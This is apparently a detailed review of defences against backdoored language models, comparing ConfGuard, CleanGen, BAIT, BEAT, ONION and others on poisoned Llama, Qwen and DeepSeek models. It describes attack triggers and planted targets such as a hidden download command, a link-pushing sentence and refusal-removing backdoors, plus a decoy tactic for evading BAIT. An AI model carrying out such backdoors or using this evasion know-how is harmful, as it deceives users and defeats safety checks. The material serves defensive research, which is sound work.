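| Attack | Input | Output the attacker wants | ASR, before → after | MT-bench, before → after | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
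| Sentiment steering (VPI-SS) | A question about Joe Biden | A negative answer | 0.35 → 0.02 | 5.08 → 5.11 | 1.50× |
| Code injection (VPI-CI) | A Python task | Code containing `print("pwned!")` | 0.45 → 0 | 5.02 → 5.14 | 1.30× |
| AutoPoison | An ordinary question | A mention of McDonald's | 0.20 → 0 | 6.10 → 6.09 | 1.21× |
| Chat Backdoor, several turns | A banking question, then one about robbery | Help with the crime | 0.65 → 0.02 | 6.31 → 6.30 | 1.19× |
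| Chat Backdoor, single turn | Both questions in one message | Help with the crime | 0.77 → 0.03 | 5.81 → 5.77 | 1.32× |

CleanGen had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) on every attack in the test, though at least one of the five other defences tied with it on three attacks. On AutoPoison, for example, fine-tuning the model again on clean data also reduced ASR to zero, with an MT-bench score of 6.15. The choice of threshold had little effect on CleanGen's ASR, which never exceeded 0.04 at values from 5 to 50.

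On average, CleanGen took 1.30 times as long per token as the undefended model. The look-ahead keeps this figure down. With $k = 1$, the reference model has to run once for every token. A larger $k$ lets it check several tokens at once, but each replacement then wastes the tokens that came after it. If CleanGen replaces a share $q$ of all tokens, and one pass of either model takes equally long, the relative time per token is

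$$\frac{(k+1)\,q}{1-(1-q)^k}$$

Li and colleagues put $q$ at 0.089. The formula then gives 2.0 for $k = 1$, 1.43 for $k = 4$ and 2.2 for $k = 20$. The measured averages were somewhat better, at 1.85, 1.30 and 1.93, and $k = 4$ was the fastest setting in both cases.

### Does the reference model have to be clean?

Wang and colleagues say that CleanGen requires a completely clean second model, and they list this as a drawback. Li and colleagues require only that the same attacker has not compromised both models. They tested this with three of the backdoors, using a model with one backdoor as the reference for a model with another. ASR was between 0 and 0.05 in all six possible pairings. This makes sense, because poisoning by a different attacker shouldn't make a model give the first attacker's text a high probability.

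The condition may still be hard to check. If an attacker has poisoned a popular public dataset and both models learned from it, both may give the target a high probability. The ratio is then close to 1, and the target passes. The reference model must also split text into the same tokens as the suspect model, so the two often come from the same family. This makes a shared source of poison more likely.

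A second problem is the strength of the reference model. Li and colleagues describe it as less capable than the suspect model, which is why a defender would not use it alone. They made theirs by fine-tuning a base model on 2,000 public examples, but the base models had 7 or 13 billion parameters, and none was smaller than the model it protected. With Llama 2 13B as the base, the MT-bench score was higher than without any defence on all five attacks, presumably because the reference model's tokens improved the answers. The tests therefore give little evidence of how the defence would perform with a reference model much weaker than the suspect model.

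The tests also don't cover legitimate specialist knowledge. If a shop fine-tunes its assistant on its own price list, the assistant might give the correct price a probability of 0.95 where the reference model gives it 0.01. The score would be 95, and CleanGen would replace the correct price with a guess. MT-bench consists of general questions, so it would not reveal this damage. CleanGen could also alter the long company disclaimer that would probably set off ConfGuard, since the reference model was not trained on it.

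### BAIT: searching for the target before deployment

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) scans a whole model before anyone uses it. Many scanners for classifiers try each possible label as the attacker's target and search for a trigger that produces it. A text generator has far too many possible outputs for that, so *BAIT* searches for the target rather than the trigger.

BAIT exploits a side effect of training. When the server assistant learns to write the download command after "cf", it also learns that "-q" follows "wget", that the address follows "-q", and so on. Those tokens occur in that order only in the poisoned examples. If a defender starts the answer to a harmless question with "wget", the model should therefore produce the rest of the command without any trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) identifies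 this as the assumption behind BAIT.

Shen and colleagues support the assumption with a theorem. Let $\alpha$ be the average probability that the model writes the complete target of $m$ tokens when the trigger is present. They derive a lower bound for $Q(t)$, the average probability of the $t$-th target token when the earlier ones are already in place, whatever the prompt. The full formula also contains the poisoning rate and the size of the vocabulary, but for realistic values it is very close to

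$$Q(t) \gtrsim \alpha^{(t+1)/m}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, the bound is 0.78 for the last token and higher for the others. The theorem assumes that the target never occurs in clean data and that the model learns all the target's tokens about equally well. These assumptions hold only roughly, and Shen and colleagues note that the true value can fall below the bound. Still, the theorem supports the doubt raised earlier about whether STAR could detect a fixed target.

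BAIT scans a model using 20 harmless prompts. It takes each token in the vocabulary in turn, places it at the start of the answer to all 20 prompts, and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. The next step depends on the entropy of that average. If the entropy is below 0.5, BAIT adds the most likely token and repeats the process. If it is 1 or above, the answers are diverging, so BAIT abandons that first token. If it is in between, BAIT tries each of the five most likely tokens and looks one step further.

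The in-between case matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. One test model had the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so a search that always took the more likely token would have chosen the wrong one. BAIT looked one token further and found that the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have". It therefore chose "have" and continued to the rest of the target.

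The final score is the average probability of the tokens in the best sequence found. BAIT reports a backdoor if this score exceeds 0.9, a threshold that *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also gives in its account of the tests. On 122 open models, about half of them poisoned, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98. Five methods that searched jointly for the trigger and the target averaged 0.61, not much better than chance. Another test used BadAgent, the source of the download command in the running example. The poisoned agent scored 0.920 and a clean one 0.481, but this is only an illustration because the test had one model of each kind.

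A BAIT scan took 13 minutes on average and about 40 minutes for a Google Gemma model with a 256,000-token vocabulary, because BAIT has to try every token. The defender needs to scan each model only once. Wang and colleagues, who appear to list BAIT as LLMScan, say that it needs access to the model's internals and the full probability distribution, but Shen and colleagues say that it needs only the output probabilities. Shen and colleagues also scanned three poisoned OpenAI models through an API that returned only the 20 most likely tokens. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly.

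Shen and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method by scattering pieces of the target through clean answers, so that the first token would no longer lead reliably to the second. With 1% poisoned examples and 1% of these decoys in the training data, the score was only 0.43, but the backdoor worked less than 5% of the time. At the higher rates the backdoor did work, and the score stayed above 0.9 until poisoned examples and decoys each made up 20% of the data. By then, the model's performance on clean inputs had dropped to two thirds of its original level, and the target appeared without the trigger in about one case in ten.

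### BEAT and Chain-of-Scrutiny

BEAT, from *Probe before You Talk* (2025), detects triggers for backdoors that remove a model's refusals. A model with such a backdoor refuses harmful requests until the trigger appears, and then complies. These backdoors have no fixed target output, because each harmful request gets its own answer. BEAT therefore attaches a known harmful request, the probe, to the user's input and measures how much the model's response to the probe changes. The model should still refuse the probe when the input is clean, so a large change indicates a trigger. The average AUROC was above 99.6% over eight attacks and three models.

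*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) had much less success with BEAT. On four of the five models tested, BEAT performed at or below chance. On the fifth, it detected 2% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 5%, where random guessing would detect 5%. The likely reason is that some of the models had no safety training. A model that already complies with harmful requests has no refusals for a trigger to remove, so the probe gives no signal. This limits where BEAT is useful but doesn't refute the original result, which came from larger models that do refuse such requests.

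Chain-of-Scrutiny needs no probabilities, so anyone who can send a prompt can use it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes the method as comparing the model's reasoning with its answer and treating a conflict as a sign of a backdoor. Li and colleagues note that it focuses on multiple-choice questions, where a conflict is easy to define, as when the reasoning supports option B but the answer is D. What would count as a conflict is less clear when the answer is a biased opinion or a piece of code.

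### What each defence reads

| Defence | Signal | Whose probabilities | What the defender needs | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Fall in input perplexity when a word is removed | GPT-2's | The input | Text classification |
| STRIP | Entropy of predictions on perturbed copies | Suspect model's | Class probabilities, many runs | Image classification, later text and audio |
| RAP | Change in a label's probability after adding a word | Suspect model's | Class probabilities, one edited embedding, clean examples | Text classification |
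| Backward probability (Sun and colleagues) | How well the answer predicts the input | Second model's | Clean training data, a second answer | Translation and dialogue |
| CleanGen | Ratio of two models' token probabilities | Both models' | Token probabilities, a reference model with the same tokens | Free text |
| BAIT | Average probability of a sequence across prompts | Suspect model's | Token probabilities, 20 clean prompts | Scanning a model for a fixed target |
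| BEAT | Change in the response to a harmful probe | Suspect model's | The model's output distribution, extra runs | Backdoors that remove refusals |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | Conflict between reasoning and answer | None | Text only | Mainly multiple-choice questions |
| ConfGuard | Unbroken run of near-certain tokens | Suspect model's | One probability per token | Free text with a long fixed target |

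Defences already used probabilities before 2025, including those of the suspect model itself. But most of the earlier methods need something to compare them with, such as a perturbed input or a second model. ConfGuard uses the suspect model's confidence directly while the model writes its answer, so it needs no reference model or second run.

BAIT is the earlier defence most similar to ConfGuard. Both look for a string that the suspect model continues with abnormal certainty, and neither uses a reference model. The main difference is that BAIT searches for the string before deployment, by trying every possible first token, while ConfGuard finds it only when someone uses the trigger. A provider could run both, but both look for a target that repeats word for word, so an attack that evades one may well evade the other.

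## What did the direct comparison find?

Wang and colleagues compared ConfGuard with ONION, CleanGen and a simple perplexity filter, all of which can judge a single case. They did not run BAIT, which judges whole models. On every dataset, ConfGuard caught the largest share of attacks on average, usually by a wide margin, but it did not always raise the fewest false alarms.

### Models, data and attacks

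Wang and colleagues put the backdoors into three open instruction-following models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and DeepSeek-7B. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In the main tests, the poisoning rate was 10%.

| Dataset | Task | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | Multiple choice, social situations | 33,400 | 1,950 |
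| CommonsenseQA | Multiple choice, general knowledge | 9,740 | 1,221 |
| UltraChat | Open-ended chat | 8,000 | 500 |

UltraChat is the closest of the three to everyday chatbot use. Its 8,000 and 500 examples are random samples from about 200,000 chats.

The comparison used five kinds of trigger. In the rare-word attack, which Wang and colleagues call Badnet after the 2017 image attack, the attacker inserts "cf", "tq", "mn", "bb" or "mb" at a random place. In the syntactic attack, a paraphrasing program rewrites the input so that it opens with a subordinate clause. For example, "How many files are in the folder?" might become "When you look in the folder, how many files are there?" In the other three, the attacker rewrites the input in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. The syntactic and style attacks add no odd word for a filter to find.

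The comparison used three targets, each a fixed string. "Script" is the download command from the running example. "URL" is a sentence that tells the user to click a link to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. "Web" is a line of HTML that puts an invisible button on a page.

Wang and colleagues ran ConfGuard on all 135 combinations of three models, three datasets, five triggers and three targets. They ran the other defences only on the 45 combinations that use Llama. Half of the test inputs carried the trigger, and the models wrote at most 50 tokens per answer. A false positive rate (FPR) listed under "poetry" is the share of ordinary questions that a defence flags when the model has a poetry backdoor.

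ConfGuard ran at its default settings. (In the AAAI version of the algorithm the alarm comes at the tenth near-certain token in a row, not the eleventh as in the preprint. The results are the same in both.) The other defences reached their verdicts as follows:

- The perplexity filter computes the input's perplexity with GPT-2 and flags it if the value is more than three standard deviations above the average for a set of clean texts.
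- ONION ran with a threshold of 5. The case counts as detected if deleting the suspicious words changes the model's answer from malicious to benign.
- For CleanGen, BERT compares the repaired answer with the original, and a similarity below 0.4 counts as an alarm.

### Results on Llama with the download command

These are the averages over the five triggers, in per cent:

| | SIQA TPR | SIQA FPR | UltraChat TPR | UltraChat FPR | CommonsenseQA TPR | CommonsenseQA FPR |
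|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard | 99.43 | 1.65 | 99.30 | 5.27 | 97.00 | 7.77 |
| CleanGen | 94.46 | 16.34 | 70.99 | 2.38 | 80.33 | 54.35 |
| Perplexity filter | 88.87 | 53.04 | 54.31 | 15.01 | 89.82 | 63.43 |
| ONION | 3.93 | 9.87 | 19.50 | 3.20 | 5.08 | 6.36 |

ConfGuard has the highest true positive rate (TPR) on all three datasets and in 14 of the 15 pairings of dataset and trigger. The exception is the rare-word attack on CommonsenseQA, where ConfGuard's TPR was 93.53%, CleanGen's was 93.74% and the perplexity filter's was 100%. The filter's result means little because it also flagged 98.75% of the clean questions.

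ConfGuard's advantage is less consistent on false alarms. It has the lowest average FPR on SIQA, but CleanGen and ONION have lower rates on UltraChat, and ONION's is slightly lower on CommonsenseQA. ONION's rates are low mostly because it flags very little, whether backdoored or clean. Subtracting FPR from TPR gives about zero for a detector that guesses at random. ONION scores −6 on SIQA, 16 on UltraChat and −1 on CommonsenseQA, while ConfGuard scores 98, 94 and 89.

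On UltraChat, ConfGuard catches more attacks than CleanGen but raises more false alarms. Out of 1,000 successful attacks and 1,000 clean chats, ConfGuard would miss 7 attacks and raise 53 false alarms, while CleanGen would miss 290 and raise 24. A service that sees very few attacks might prefer CleanGen. CleanGen might also catch more attacks with a different similarity threshold, but Wang and colleagues report only one.

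ConfGuard's TPR hardly depends on the trigger. Its lowest value in these tests is 93.17%, for the Bible style on CommonsenseQA. CleanGen's TPR on UltraChat, by contrast, ranges from 89% for rare words to 48% for the Bible style. One would expect this consistency from ConfGuard because it checks only the answer, which is the same string whichever trigger is used.

### Other targets and other models

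The next table gives ConfGuard's average TPR in per cent. The URL averages for Qwen and DeepSeek are calculated from the results for the individual triggers.

| Model | Target | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Script | 99.43 | 99.30 | 97.00 |
| Llama | Web | 99.88 | 99.55 | 97.19 |
| Llama | URL | 96.59 | 98.52 | 98.32 |
| Qwen | Script | 99.69 | 98.79 | 94.06 |
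| Qwen | URL | 99.40 | 99.27 | 93.61 |
| DeepSeek | Script | 99.79 | 99.66 | 97.74 |
| DeepSeek | URL | 96.54 | 93.01 | 94.50 |

ConfGuard works on all three models but is weakest when the target is the URL sentence. It caught fewer than 90% of attacks in only four of the 135 combinations, and all four had this target. The lowest rate was 83.47%, for rare words on Llama and SIQA. Length is probably one reason, because the sentence has only around a dozen tokens, and a single uncertain token near the middle leaves too few on either side for ConfGuard to detect the attack. But length can't be the whole explanation, because detection rates for the other four triggers on Llama and SIQA were at least 99.6% with the same sentence.

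CommonsenseQA tends to give the lowest TPRs, perhaps because the target appears least often during training on that dataset. When Wang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, the TPR on CommonsenseQA kept rising until the rate reached about 15%, but on the other two datasets it was close to 100% throughout. On Llama, the average FPR for the URL and Web targets was between 0.61% and 6.49%, much like that for the script. However, the script's average FPR reached 18.58% with Qwen on CommonsenseQA.

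Changing the target affected CleanGen far more. On UltraChat, its average TPR fell from 71% for the script to 16% for the URL sentence, so ConfGuard's lead over CleanGen is larger in the full results than in the main table. The perplexity filter stayed near 57% across all three targets, and ONION averaged 24%.

Wang and colleagues also varied ConfGuard's settings on Llama. With a probability threshold below 0.98, it caught nearly all attacks but raised many more false alarms. Above 0.99, it began to miss attacks, mostly on CommonsenseQA. They recommend values between 0.98 and 0.995. The best length was about 14 on SIQA and UltraChat and about 9 on CommonsenseQA. They found these values by testing on triggered answers, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger won't have. That defender would probably have to keep the default length of 10 or choose one from clean answers alone.

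### A second comparison, from the designers of a rival monitor

In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran ConfGuard at the same settings against much the same defences while testing their own confidence monitor. DualSentinel computes the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens at each step and averages it over the last five steps. If the average stays low and steady for six steps in a row, DualSentinel stops the answer and resends the request with an added instruction to rephrase it. A clean model follows the new instruction, and the low entropy disappears. A backdoored model tends to write the target again because the trigger is still in the input. DualSentinel reports an attack only if the low entropy returns.

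Qwen2.5-7B is the one backdoored model that both comparisons used. The figures below are for Alpaca, a set of general instructions, with a long refusal as the target. They are averages over four triggers (a word, a phrase, a sentence and a pair of triggers that must occur together), in per cent:

| | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| DualSentinel | 99.97 | 6.96 |
| ConfGuard | 100 | 19.99 |
| CleanGen | 100 | 78.14 |
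| Perplexity filter | 92.02 | 33.53 |
| ONION | 43.81 | 1.02 |

This supports the main claim about ConfGuard's TPR. ConfGuard caught every backdoor attack with the long target on this model and on Llama-2-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, it caught at least 98.6% of attacks whose target was a web address. But its FPR here was well above most of the figures Wang and colleagues report, and on Llama-2-7B with the same dataset it was 34%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to simple factual questions, which a clean model also answers with great certainty. With the short target "Trump is mediocre.", ConfGuard caught no attacks, as its counting rule implies, whereas DualSentinel caught between 80 and 99%.

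Each comparison favours its authors' own method, so neither is a neutral ranking. Pang and colleagues had an incentive to show ConfGuard missing attacks, yet in their tests it missed almost none with long targets.

### Why the earlier defences scored badly

Wang and colleagues say that ONION fails because it looks for single odd words, and the syntactic and style triggers contain none. This explanation fits four of the five attacks but not the rare-word attack, which is the kind ONION was built to catch. On that attack, it caught 3.59% on SIQA and 2.65% on CommonsenseQA. When Pang and colleagues tested ONION with the made-up word "BadMagic" as the trigger, it caught 86% on Qwen2.5-7B with about 1% false alarms. So something other than the type of trigger must have lowered ONION's detection rate in the ConfGuard tests.

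They describe the perplexity filter as poor against static triggers and cite its high FPR for rare words, the Bible style and poetry. Poetry is an odd example, since the filter's FPR on SIQA and CommonsenseQA was lowest for that attack. The average FPR of 53% on SIQA is also surprising, because the rule is meant to flag only inputs with perplexity far above the clean average.

Wang and colleagues suggest that CleanGen raised false alarms on CommonsenseQA because its reference model differed from the suspect model in size and fine-tuning data. The reference model would then assign low probabilities to many correct answers, and CleanGen would replace them. Pang and colleagues give a similar reason for their own results, where the reference was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. This explanation is plausible but incomplete in both cases. For the rare-word attack on CommonsenseQA, CleanGen's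 FPR was 1.36% when the planted target was the HTML button, 15.87% when it was the URL sentence and 51.72% when it was the script. A general mismatch on CommonsenseQA should have raised the FPR for all three targets. Pang and colleagues also got an FPR of about 100% on Llama-2-7B, even though the reference model there had seven billion parameters too.

### Time and memory

Wang and colleagues measured cost in one setting: Llama on SIQA, with rare words as the trigger and the script as the target.

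| | Average time | Relative to no defence | GPU memory | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.42 s | 1 | 32,670 MB | |
| ConfGuard | 5.44 s | 1.004 | 32,670 MB | 0 MB |
| Perplexity filter | 7.33 s | 1.35 | 34,002 MB | 1,332 MB |
| ONION | 10.94 s | 2.02 | 34,002 MB | 1,332 MB |
| CleanGen | 13.12 s | 2.42 | 39,738 MB | 7,068 MB |

ConfGuard adds 0.02 seconds because it only checks a number the model has already computed against a threshold. The other three defences each need a second model in memory, and CleanGen's is the largest.

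The times for ONION and CleanGen probably reflect their conversion into detectors more than the defences themselves. To detect a backdoor with ONION, the defender has to generate answers from both the original and the filtered input and compare them, which takes about twice as long as generating one answer. CleanGen as a detector needs both the original answer and the repaired one. Li and colleagues measured CleanGen at 1.30 times the usual time per token, so the two answers together should take about 2.3 times as long as one, close to the 2.42 in the table. A service that used CleanGen only to repair answers, as designed, would not need the original answer.

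The perplexity filter's 1.9 extra seconds are harder to explain. The filter needs only one pass of a small model over a short question, while ONION needs one pass for every word and still finished within about twice the normal time. Wang and colleagues do not break the times down. Perhaps the filter's figure includes the time spent computing perplexities for the clean reference texts, which a defender would do only once.

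Pang and colleagues timed the defences on two Qwen models. ConfGuard took 1.007 times as long as no defence, the perplexity filter 1.03 times, CleanGen 1.04 times and ONION 1.82 times. ConfGuard therefore added negligible time in both sets of measurements, but these timings do not reproduce its large speed advantage over CleanGen.

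## Was the comparison fair to the earlier defences?

The comparison was only partly fair. It is a reasonable test of ConfGuard but a poor guide to how well ONION and CleanGen work. Both repair text rather than detect attacks, so Wang and colleagues had to define what counted as a detection for each, choose thresholds, and decide which cases counted as attacks. The last decision had the largest effect.

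### Which cases count as attacks

Only answers that contain the whole target string count as attacks. Wang and colleagues don't report the number of such answers or the attack success rates. But a percentage with two decimals fits only certain fractions, so a reader can often work out that count.

Take the Bible-style trigger on UltraChat, with the download command as the target. The true positive rates (TPRs) of ConfGuard, CleanGen and ONION were 99.65, 48.25 and 7.69%, which are 285, 138 and 22 out of 286. Their false positive rates (FPRs) were 4.90, 2.38 and 2.24%, which are 35, 17 and 16 out of 714. The two groups add up to 1,000, or the 500 test chats once with the trigger and once without. So the backdoor apparently fired on only 286 of the 500 triggered chats, and the other 214 joined the clean group. The same calculation works for the other four triggers, assuming that no clean chat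 produced the command:

| Trigger | Triggered chats that produced the command, out of 500 | ConfGuard's reported TPR | Attacks caught, as a share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 426 | 99.06% | 84.4% |
| Syntax | 438 | 98.63% | 86.4% |
| Bible | 286 | 99.65% | 57.0% |
| Shakespeare | 375 | 100% | 75.0% |
| Poetry | 355 | 99.15% | 70.4% |

For the Bible style, counting every input that contains a trigger would lower ConfGuard's TPR from 99.65% to 57% if it flagged none of the 214 added inputs, or to about 59% if it flagged them at its usual false-alarm rate. CleanGen's TPR would fall from 48% to about 28%, so ConfGuard's would still be higher.

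The narrower definition, which counts a triggered question as an attack only if the backdoor activates, is defensible for ConfGuard, since it has nothing to detect in a harmless answer. The definition suits input filters less well, because correctly flagging a triggered question would count as a false positive if the backdoor then failed to activate.

The definition may also slightly inflate ConfGuard's results. A model is more likely to complete the string when it is confident of every token, so the excluded cases may include partial commands that ConfGuard would have missed. But any partial command it did flag counts as a false alarm.

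### Why ONION missed rare words

On SIQA, ONION caught 3.59% of rare-word attacks when the target was the script, 21.00% when it was the URL sentence and 65.83% when it was the HTML button. ONION works only on the question, where the target never appears, so it should delete much the same words in all three tests. As noted earlier, Wang and colleagues' explanation for ONION's failures doesn't cover rare words. The difference probably comes from what the model does once the trigger is gone.

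The CommonsenseQA figures suggest the cause. For rare words and the script, the FPR was 6.89% for ONION, 13.79% for ConfGuard, 34.48% for ConfGuard's windowed-perplexity variant and 51.72% for CleanGen. These match 2, 4, 10 and 15 out of 29, truncated rather than rounded to two decimals, but the test had 1,221 questions without a trigger. If the other 1,192 clean questions were moved to the attack group, that group had 2,413 cases, and the reported TPRs fit that total (64 cases for ONION, 2,257 for ConfGuard). A clean question could join the attack group only if the model answered it with the command.

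The figures for the other two targets fit the same pattern:

| Target | Answers without the target | Answers with the target | Clean questions answered with the target, at least | ONION's TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 932 | 1,510 | 289 (24%) | 57.61% |
| Web | 220 | 2,222 | 1,001 (82%) | 9.04% |
| Script | 29 | 2,413 | 1,192 (98%) | 2.65% |

If this reconstruction is right, the model with the script backdoor wrote the download command in reply to nearly every question, with or without a trigger, so deleting the trigger "cf" could not have stopped it. Triggers left in the clean questions by mistake would not explain the pattern, because ONION should then have removed many of them and scored well. It is unclear why a model trained on 90% clean examples would behave this way.

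For the URL sentence, where the leak was smallest, ONION caught 870 cases. If all of them came from triggered questions, it stopped at least 71% of the attacks. That is close to the three quarters of trigger words it found in the original tests by Qi and colleagues. On SIQA, the FPRs for the script are consistent with a clean group of only 96, while those for the HTML button are consistent only with a larger one. The same leak therefore probably explains the gap between 3.59% and 65.83%.

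The leak also helps explain CleanGen's erratic false positive rates for rare words on CommonsenseQA, which are 3 out of 220 for the button, 148 out of 932 for the URL sentence and 15 out of 29 for the script. ConfGuard's alarms on these models were correct, since the answers did contain the command. But the owner of a model that answers ordinary questions with a shell command would notice the fault without a monitor.

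By the stated rule, ONION detects an attack when its filtering turns a malicious answer into a benign one. A case whose original answer lacks the target cannot meet that condition, so ONION's false positive rate should always be zero. But it was 37.50% on SIQA with rare words and the script, so Wang and colleagues must have applied a looser rule than the one they describe.

Their explanation does hold for syntax and style. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on several attacks, with ONION set to flag about 5% of clean inputs. It caught 2.4% of syntactic triggers and 3.5 to 5.8% of emotional-tone triggers, no better than chance. The one high score for a style trigger in the ConfGuard tests, 90.10% for poetry with the HTML button on UltraChat, came with a false positive rate of 52.35%.

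### CleanGen as a detector

Wang and colleagues based CleanGen's verdicts on the BERT comparison described earlier, raising an alarm when the similarity fell below 0.4. They took the idea from a test by Sun and colleagues. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes that test as rewriting the input and checking whether the answer changes much in meaning. Sun and colleagues had already shown the test's weakness with the dialogue model that gave its name as "David" or "John" depending on the wording.

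The converted CleanGen has the same weakness. Suppose a user asks for a cat's name, and the model suggests "Luna" with a probability of 0.7. If the reference model gives "Luna" a probability of 0.03, the ratio is about 23, which is above CleanGen's threshold of 20, so the reference model may supply "Milo" instead. Both names are good answers, but the BERT comparison may rate them as different enough to raise a false alarm.

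The opposite error is also possible. CleanGen might change "Click https://huggingface.co/ for more information" to "Click here for more information". This removes the attacker's link, but the two sentences are so similar that the case would count as missed.

Even a complete repair may not push the similarity below 0.4. Liu and colleagues used a larger relative of BERT to measure how similar their models' answers were to the attacker's target sentence. On three models, a rare-word attack almost never worked, yet the answers still had an average similarity of about 0.46 to the target. The scale may differ for the BERT model in the ConfGuard tests. But an ordinary answer looks more like another English sentence than like a shell command, which could explain why CleanGen's TPR for rare words on UltraChat was 88.96% with the script and only 6.50% with the URL sentence.

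Reporting the attack success rate (ASR) after repair would have avoided these problems. The targets were fixed strings, so Wang and colleagues could have calculated it by searching the repaired answers for them. Li and colleagues had published a script for calculating ASR with CleanGen's code. Wang and colleagues could also have compared accuracy on the two multiple-choice datasets before and after repair to measure how much the repair worsened results for ordinary users.

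Liu and colleagues did score CleanGen this way, on a Llama 2 model with 1% poisoned data. It cut the success rates of three attacks from 89.95%, 98.75% and 99.55% to zero, with almost no change in clean accuracy. One of the three used the same sentence structure as the syntactic attack in the ConfGuard tests. The conditions favoured CleanGen, because the reference model was clean and trained for the same task. Still, if ConfGuard blocks 99.3% of otherwise successful attacks, 0.7% get through, so the two defences might differ little on this measure.

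An operator may want to know that an attack took place, and CleanGen doesn't report this. A more natural detector would count the tokens that CleanGen replaces, and would need no second answer or similarity threshold. Li and colleagues found that CleanGen replaced more tokens in triggered answers than in clean ones for four of their five attacks. The exception was the code injection, where the malicious line is a small part of the program.

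### CleanGen's cost and its reference model

As explained earlier, the reported latency of 2.42 times normal probably reflects CleanGen's conversion into a detector. CleanGen may also have been handicapped by a small reference model. Wang and colleagues don't name that model, but their memory figures suggest its size. Their undefended Llama model took 32,670 MB for eight billion parameters, or about four bytes each. At that rate, the extra 7,068 MB for CleanGen would hold fewer than two billion parameters, and BERT takes up some of that space. Even at two bytes each, it would hold only about 3.5 billion. Li and colleagues never used a reference model smaller than the model it protected. Wang and colleagues attribute CleanGen's false alarms partly to the size difference between the two models, but they chose the reference model.

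Their claim that CleanGen needs a completely clean reference model is also too strong, because CleanGen still worked in its own tests with backdoored reference models. Answer quality held up fairly well in those tests. The worst pairing lowered the MT-bench score from 5.81 to 5.51, and both pairings for the code-injection attack raised it.

### One threshold, one model and one run

Wang and colleagues tested each earlier defence at a single threshold, and only on Llama. ConfGuard also had fixed default thresholds, but they tried a range of values for both on the same three datasets. They report no such search for the earlier defences and no ROC curves.

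They set ONION's threshold at 5 without giving a reason. Qi and colleagues recommend tuning it on clean data, or setting it to zero if there is none. In their own tests on film reviews, with rare words as triggers and BERT as the classifier, the tuned threshold lowered ASR by 59.7 percentage points and a threshold of zero lowered it by 84.4. Other comparisons followed this advice. *WeDef* (2022) tuned the threshold on held-out data, and *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* used zero.

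With a fixed threshold, ONION can also delete a word from a short input but keep the same word in a long one. If a question of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 20, inserting a word to which GPT-2 gives a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to 26.9, provided the other probabilities stay the same. The word therefore scores 6.9, and ONION deletes it. In a message of 100 tokens with the same initial perplexity, the word raises perplexity only to 21.3, so it scores 1.3 and ONION keeps it.

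A detector can look poor at one threshold even if its scores separate poisoned from clean texts well. In one test by Liu and colleagues, on news articles with two trigger words, ONION caught only 50.5% of attacks at an FPR of 5.3%, but its AUROC was 94%. The version of ONION in the ConfGuard tests has no such score, because it compares two answers and outputs yes or no. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* instead used the change in perplexity as the score. That version doesn't depend on the suspect model's answers, so the leak described above would not have affected it.

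A fairer test would set every defence to the same false positive rate on held-out clean data and then compare true positive rates. *SAFER* (2026) goes further and presents a defence that controls an error rate by design.

Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs and no error bars. Liu and colleagues trained their own attack with three random seeds, and its ASR varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 percentage points on general instructions and about 1 point in the worst classification case. Repeated runs would have shown whether the model that answered nearly everything with the download command was an accident of one training run. Error bars would have shown how imprecise some of the figures are. For example, if ConfGuard's FPR of 13.79% on CommonsenseQA is 4 out of 29, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 31%.

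### The defences that did not run

Wang and colleagues list RAP and BAIT (under the name LLMScan) in a table of features but do not test them. They argue that both need the full probability distribution, which users of a commercial service cannot see. But in their other setting, the provider runs the defence and has full access to the model, so this reason does not apply. A better reason for leaving out RAP is that Yang and colleagues designed it for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Leaving out BEAT is also easy to defend, because it looks for backdoors that remove refusals and none of the attacks did that.

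The absence of Chain-of-Scrutiny is harder to explain. It needs only text, and two of the three datasets consist of multiple-choice questions, the task it suits best. Wang and colleagues borrowed its rule for turning ONION into a detector, so they knew the method. They mention Chain-of-Scrutiny as a defence against attacks at inference time but don't explain why they left it out.

BAIT would have been the most informative defence to add. It classifies whole models, so its results could not go in the same table, but at its average of 13 minutes per scan, it could have checked all 45 backdoored models with fixed targets in the Llama comparison in less than ten hours. Wherever BAIT recovered the target, a plain text search could then have caught every exact copy of it, without reading probabilities during generation.

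## How often would the monitor raise false alarms in use?

In Wang and colleagues' tests, ConfGuard wrongly flagged 3% to 7% of clean answers on open-ended chats, across all models, triggers and targets. On the two multiple-choice datasets, the rate ranged from zero to 60%. An operator can't assume that either range would hold in use, because the test answers were at most 50 tokens long and every model in the main tests had a backdoor.

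### The spread behind the averages

The table gives the lowest, median and highest false positive rate (FPR), in per cent, across the ten combinations of the five triggers and two targets, the download command and the URL sentence.

| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.09 / 0.33 / 7.29 | 4.34 / 5.28 / 6.65 | 0.08 / 2.88 / 21.95 |
| Qwen | 0.18 / 1.03 / 2.48 | 5.84 / 6.31 / 7.11 | 3.30 / 19.56 / 60.12 |
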